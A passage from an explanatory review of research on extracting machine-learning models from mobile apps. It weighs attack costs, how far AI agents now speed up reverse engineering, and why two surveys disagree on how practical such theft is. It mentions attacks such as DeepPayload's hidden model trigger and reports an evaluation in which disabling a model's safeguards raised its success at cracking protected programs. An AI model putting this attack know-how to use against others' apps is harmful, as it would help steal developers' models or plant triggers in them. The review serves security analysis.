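| Converting model files | ML-Doctor | For each format |

App-package attacks need little computation, energy or labour. Once the scanner works, scanning another thousand apps takes only more computer time. A memory attack needs new work for each app, and Nayan and colleagues describe such attacks as semi-automatic and partly dependent on luck.

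The work of converting files may also grow. Nayan and colleagues found that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the frameworks most popular with researchers, had become relatively less common in apps over four years as newer ones appeared. Most attack tools support only those two, so fewer app models will work with them without conversion.

These costs matter much more in a survey of thousands of models than to a thief who wants one valuable model. Sun and colleagues' estimate of what a model costs to develop assumes that each engineer earns $145,000 a year. At that rate, two people would cost about $5,600 for one week, the longest the review team allowed for getting a project to work. That is 0.7% of the $772,040 that Sun and colleagues estimate a thief would save, and a month's work by two people would be about 3%. Spending this much makes little sense for a model that resembles a free public one,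 but it could easily pay off for a commercial face-recognition model.

### Whether AI agents have cut the work

Much of this work is programming or studying other people's programs, and AI agents have become good at both. An attacker may need to reverse engineer an app, which means working out what it does without its source code, to find where it decrypts its model or what input the model expects.

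*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI models with people on two small reverse-engineering tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten best of 48 human participants. The three models took about 11 minutes per task, while the people took 75 minutes on one task and 47 on the other. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it themselves, so an attacker wouldn't have to rely on a company's service.

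The agents read large amounts of code at once, which may not work for big apps. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the type of program, were too long even for a model that can read a million tokens (word fragments) at a time.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They wrote 19 new programs, averaging about 17,000 lines of code, so that no AI model could have seen them before. They then built 262 versions, many with added protections such as decrypting only small parts of the program at a time, detecting debuggers and deceiving anyone who copies the program's memory. A memory attack on a well-protected app could face similar obstacles.

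| AI model | Versions with a usable result, out of 262 | Fully solved, as a share of usable results | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | $17.80 | 46 minutes |

At the salary in Sun and colleagues' estimate, $13.50 pays for about 11 minutes of an engineer's time. Protection lowered GPT-6 Astra's average score by only 0.10 points out of 6, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra also got full marks in every usable run on unfamiliar file formats. That skill would help with models stored in a vendor's own format.

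GPT-6 Astra's main obstacle was that it often refused to help. It fully solved 57% of all 262 versions. When its developer switched off the safeguards and the spending limit, it solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. Spence and colleagues caution that someone still has to work out which of the four answers is right. This should be easier when stealing a model, because a thief can run the recovered model on a few photos and check whether its outputs make sense.

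Agents have also improved at getting other people's research code to run, a task that took up much of the review team's time. In March 2026, *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* reported that an automatic system had fully run only about 7% of the security projects it tried, or about 28% of those that people had managed to run. The same month, *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents still often failed to install all the software a research project needed, or chose incompatible versions.

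By November, *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had raised the success rate for setting up software from 52.0% to 85.0% on one set of projects and from 46.3% to 70.4% on another. Its method saves working stages of the installation so that the agent can return to the last good one after a mistake. It also cut setup costs by up to 94.5%. These projects differ from the ones in the March studies, so the figures don't show exactly how much agents improved between March and November.

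The choice of agent matters too. In a test reported in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code fixed compatibility problems without being told to. Codex did so less consistently, and with the same instructions it got 47.2% of the results right on average.

The highest success rates come from projects that agents have already cleaned up. In *ReproBridge* (2026), coding agents first repaired and reorganised the code from machine-learning papers, and all four AI models tested then reproduced the results more than 90% of the time on average. Success fell most when the code or the software setup instructions were missing. This is a serious limitation for extraction attacks, because the review team found no code for most of them, and an agent would have to rebuild those from the papers' descriptions.

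None of these studies tested agents on extracting models from phones, so we don't know how much labour they would save an attacker. Agents should be most useful for converting files, repairing DeepSniffer's log files and extending DeepSteal to new network designs, since these are ordinary programming tasks. They can't reduce the days of memory hammering that DeepSteal needs or the millions of recordings that some power attacks need, and a banking app will still require a local account.

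## Why two reviews reach different verdicts

The two reviews' verdicts conflict less than they seem to because they are based on different evidence. Nayan and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that "certain attacks may not be practical or scalable", ran extraction tools on models from real apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who called the threats to on-device AI "practically exploitable" in 2026, collected published results for six kinds of attack, most of which have aims other than stealing models.

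### The best case for each

A published success rate usually describes targets that the attack's own developers picked. Nayan and colleagues tried the tools on other targets, which is much closer to what a thief would face. They also reported that ModelXtractor failed, although one of them had helped to create it. Their claim is also limited to "certain attacks", which don't include taking files out of app packages, a problem they call critical. Their evidence is weaker because most of their other trials ended in software failures.

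The best argument for the other verdict is that an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose half of models are stored in plaintext and a memory attack recovers a fifth of the rest. An attacker who copies the plaintext models and tries the memory attack on the others gets 60% of the models, even though the memory attack usually fails.

Several of the papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed also tested real apps. Besides REOM and DeMistify, they describe an attack that tampers with the code that prepares an app's images, which worked on 81.56% of 320 apps. DeepPayload, which plants a hidden trigger in a model, worked on 54 of 116 apps. An attack that trained substitute models on the apps' outputs fooled the models in ten apps 66.6% of the time on average.

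All three attacks aim to make a model give wrong answers, so these percentages are not theft rates. They can also understate how hard the attacks are to carry out. Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out that to fool someone else's app, an attacker has to control what its camera captures or get the victim to install an altered version.

The argument that a thief needs only one route also depends on what the thief wants. It works if any model will do, but a thief who wants a particular face-recognition model and finds it encrypted isn't helped by other models being in plaintext.

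### How Tsiatsikas and colleagues found their papers

The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2019 to 2025. The search for attacks returned 192 results, and a separate search for defences returned 80. Removing duplicates left 260 records. The team rejected 170 based on their titles and abstracts and another 29 after reading them in full. Of the remaining 61 papers, 17 were about attacks. The team classed four of these as intellectual-property attacks, meaning theft of models, and two as physical attacks. Both physical attacks also extract models or their architectures through side channels.

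To be included, a paper had to describe its method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The team judged this by reading the papers, without running any code, so an attack that no longer works could still pass. A paper's evaluation could use either a real system or a widely accepted benchmark, which is one reason the results are so mixed.

The search terms had a larger effect. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain "on-device inference", "edge inference", "on-device model", "mobile AI" or "TinyML" (machine learning on very small chips). Many researchers who steal neural networks through side channels or queries have no reason to use these phrases. The search can miss even work on phones. Huang, Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Jialin Liu and Han Wang that infers a model's architecture from a device's power use. Its title refers to "on-device deep learning", which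 matches none of the five phrases, and the paper is not among the 17.

Of the 25 attacks that Nayan and colleagues list, only one, Smart App Attack, is among the 17 in the 2026 review. That review leaves out all 14 of their communication-based attacks and all seven of their query attacks, and only a few of these are too old for its 2019 cut-off. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models, but none of the four intellectual-property papers in the 2026 review uses this as its main method.

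Some of these omissions are reasonable, because the review covers end-user devices and many of the missing attacks target servers. But the omissions leave the review with too little evidence for its claim that physical attacks are the most potent and reliable.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues leave the best-known memory attack, ModelXtractor, out of their attack tables, apparently by mistake. They list *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the paper by Sun and colleagues that introduced the attack, as a defence called SecureDL that uses homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data. Sun and colleagues built no such system, and the description may belong to another paper.

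### What the percentages count

The review summarises the effectiveness of each kind of attack as a range. The figures in these ranges measure very different things:

| Kind of attack | Papers | Range in the review | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 2 | 97.2–100% | How accurately one attack identified architectures on a phone GPU |
| Intellectual property | 4 | 33.83–99% | Lowest: share of unique app models left unprotected. Highest: recovery of 18 well-known compiled models |
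| Fooling models | 6 | 10.23–99.12% | Lowest: ordinary black-box attacks, run as a comparison for REOM. Highest: attacks on Drebin, a malware detector |
| Data privacy | 2 | 92–93% | How well an attacker could link sensor data to a user |
| Tampering | 2 | 20–93.5% | Highest: how often a model recognised DeepPayload's trigger |
| Draining resources | 1 | 14–21% | Extra battery use |

Tsiatsikas and colleagues attribute the wide range for intellectual-property attacks partly to the number of queries and the complexity of the target. Neither factor affects the lowest figure, which depends on how many developers protect their models. The 99% figure measures how well a tool rebuilds a model from compiled code, and would stay the same if every developer started encrypting their models.

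The two figures therefore can't be combined into a meaningful estimate of the chance of stealing a model from an app. Their simple average is about 66%, but weighting them by the number of models gives about 34%, because one figure covers roughly 3,000 models and the other only 18.

Both ends of the range for physical attacks come from one of the category's two papers. The other paper reports that side-channel information made extraction up to 5.8 times as effective, which isn't a success rate. The range therefore shows how one attack performed under two conditions, not how results vary across physical attacks.

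The top figure for tampering, 93.5%, is also easy to misread. It is the highest rate at which DeepPayload's trigger worked once it was in a model. The attack itself succeeded on 47% of the real apps tested.

### Which inconsistencies matter

The introduction mentions 71 reviewed works, but the selection table gives 61. The difference is probably the ten earlier surveys that the team discusses separately, so the discrepancy is harmless.

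Counting the review by Nayan and colleagues as an attack paper is harder to justify, because the selection rules exclude surveys. The choice is defensible because they also ran experiments, but it meant that the proportion of files that were unprotected was listed among the success rates. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also write that Nayan's team extracted 16,500 models, but more than half of those were protected.

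Other choices seem to break the team's rules. The rules exclude work on federated learning, in which many devices train a model together, but one of the two privacy papers is about that. They also exclude earlier versions of papers already on the list, but two of the 17 attack papers, from 2021 and 2024, are probably versions of one study. The two papers share the same six authors, have similar titles and use the same abbreviation in the table.

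The most serious inconsistency is in the conclusion, which says that every category has at least one attack that is at least 93% effective. The only paper on draining resources reports at most 21% in the summary table and 25% in another table, and both figures are increases in battery use, not success rates. The claim matters because the team use it to support their verdict that the threats can be exploited in practice.

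The body of the review is more cautious. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite Nayan and colleagues to say that memory and side-channel attacks work in test environments but often fail on real apps. They blame a lack of reproducibility, but that is a separate problem, since DeepSniffer reproduced and still failed on app models. The two reviews agree on the main point and disagree only when the later one sums up all six kinds of attack together.

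### What other recent reviews conclude

In July 2026, Huang, Zheng and colleagues reached an intermediate verdict. They reran no attacks and describe no search procedure. They call model stealing "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption and their own software for running models. They argue that an attacker may be able to access a model on the phone without recovering a complete and usable copy.

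They also rate attackers by what the attacker must control. Taking model files from one's own installation is often realistic, as is watching a model run on one's own phone. Spying on another person's phone or breaking into a TEE is much harder. These ratings help readers judge a paper's assumptions, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

"Far from trivial" is also too general. The *THEMIS* survey, led by the review's first author, Yujin Huang, found 98% of .tflite models unencrypted. Stealing those files is fairly trivial, so the description fits only models with real protection.

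Reviews with a wider scope tend to sound more alarmed. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) covers about 30 to 40 side-channel studies without rerunning any of them. It prioritizes highly cited and foundational papers, then adds recent ones and work on different kinds of hardware. This selection is sensible for explaining the field but a poor basis for estimating success rates, because failed attacks are unlikely to become well known. The review describes *BarraCUDA* as reconstructing a model's parameters with high accuracy, although the attack recovered weights from no more than two layers.

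Zhao and colleagues call model extraction a systemic threat, but they mean mainly to commercial cloud services, and their survey includes no new experiments. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) describes how an attacker near a device could combine two routes. The attacker trains a substitute to match the target's answers and its side-channel signal at the same time, by minimising

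ℓ + λℓₛ

where ℓ is the error in the answers, ℓₛ is the error in predicting the signal, and λ sets how much the signal counts. The formula explains the idea, but doesn't tell us whether the extra signal would help against a real app.

### What would settle the question

A better review would test every attack on the same set of models from real apps. The set should include plaintext models, encrypted models and, if the team can find any, models inside a TEE. The review should also separate free public models from ones a company would want to protect.

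Showing that ModelXtractor rarely works on encrypted models would require testing many more of them than anyone has. Its ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. Even if Nayan and colleagues had tried all 27 suitable models and failed every time, that upper limit would have fallen only to about 13%. Getting it below 5% would take 72 failures in a row.

Extraction results are hard to check because a team that extracts an encrypted model normally has no original to compare it with. Some developers might supply originals in confidence. The team could also build test apps around models it already has, using the same protection as commercial apps. Test apps would be less realistic, so ideally a review would use both methods.

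The team should also decide what counts as success before starting. For a copied file, they could require that it loads and gives the same answers as the app on 1,000 new inputs. For a substitute, they could set a minimum fidelity and require the substitute to do better than the best model the attacker could have built without querying the target. Every attack should have the same limits on time and money.

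Finally, the review should report every attempt, including those where the app never ran its model, the tool broke, or the tool ran properly and recovered nothing. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend publishing negative results for query attacks, and the same advice applies to the other routes. Some of this would take little work. If Nayan and colleagues published what happened to each of their ten models, readers could at least see how many of the failures were real tests of the attack.
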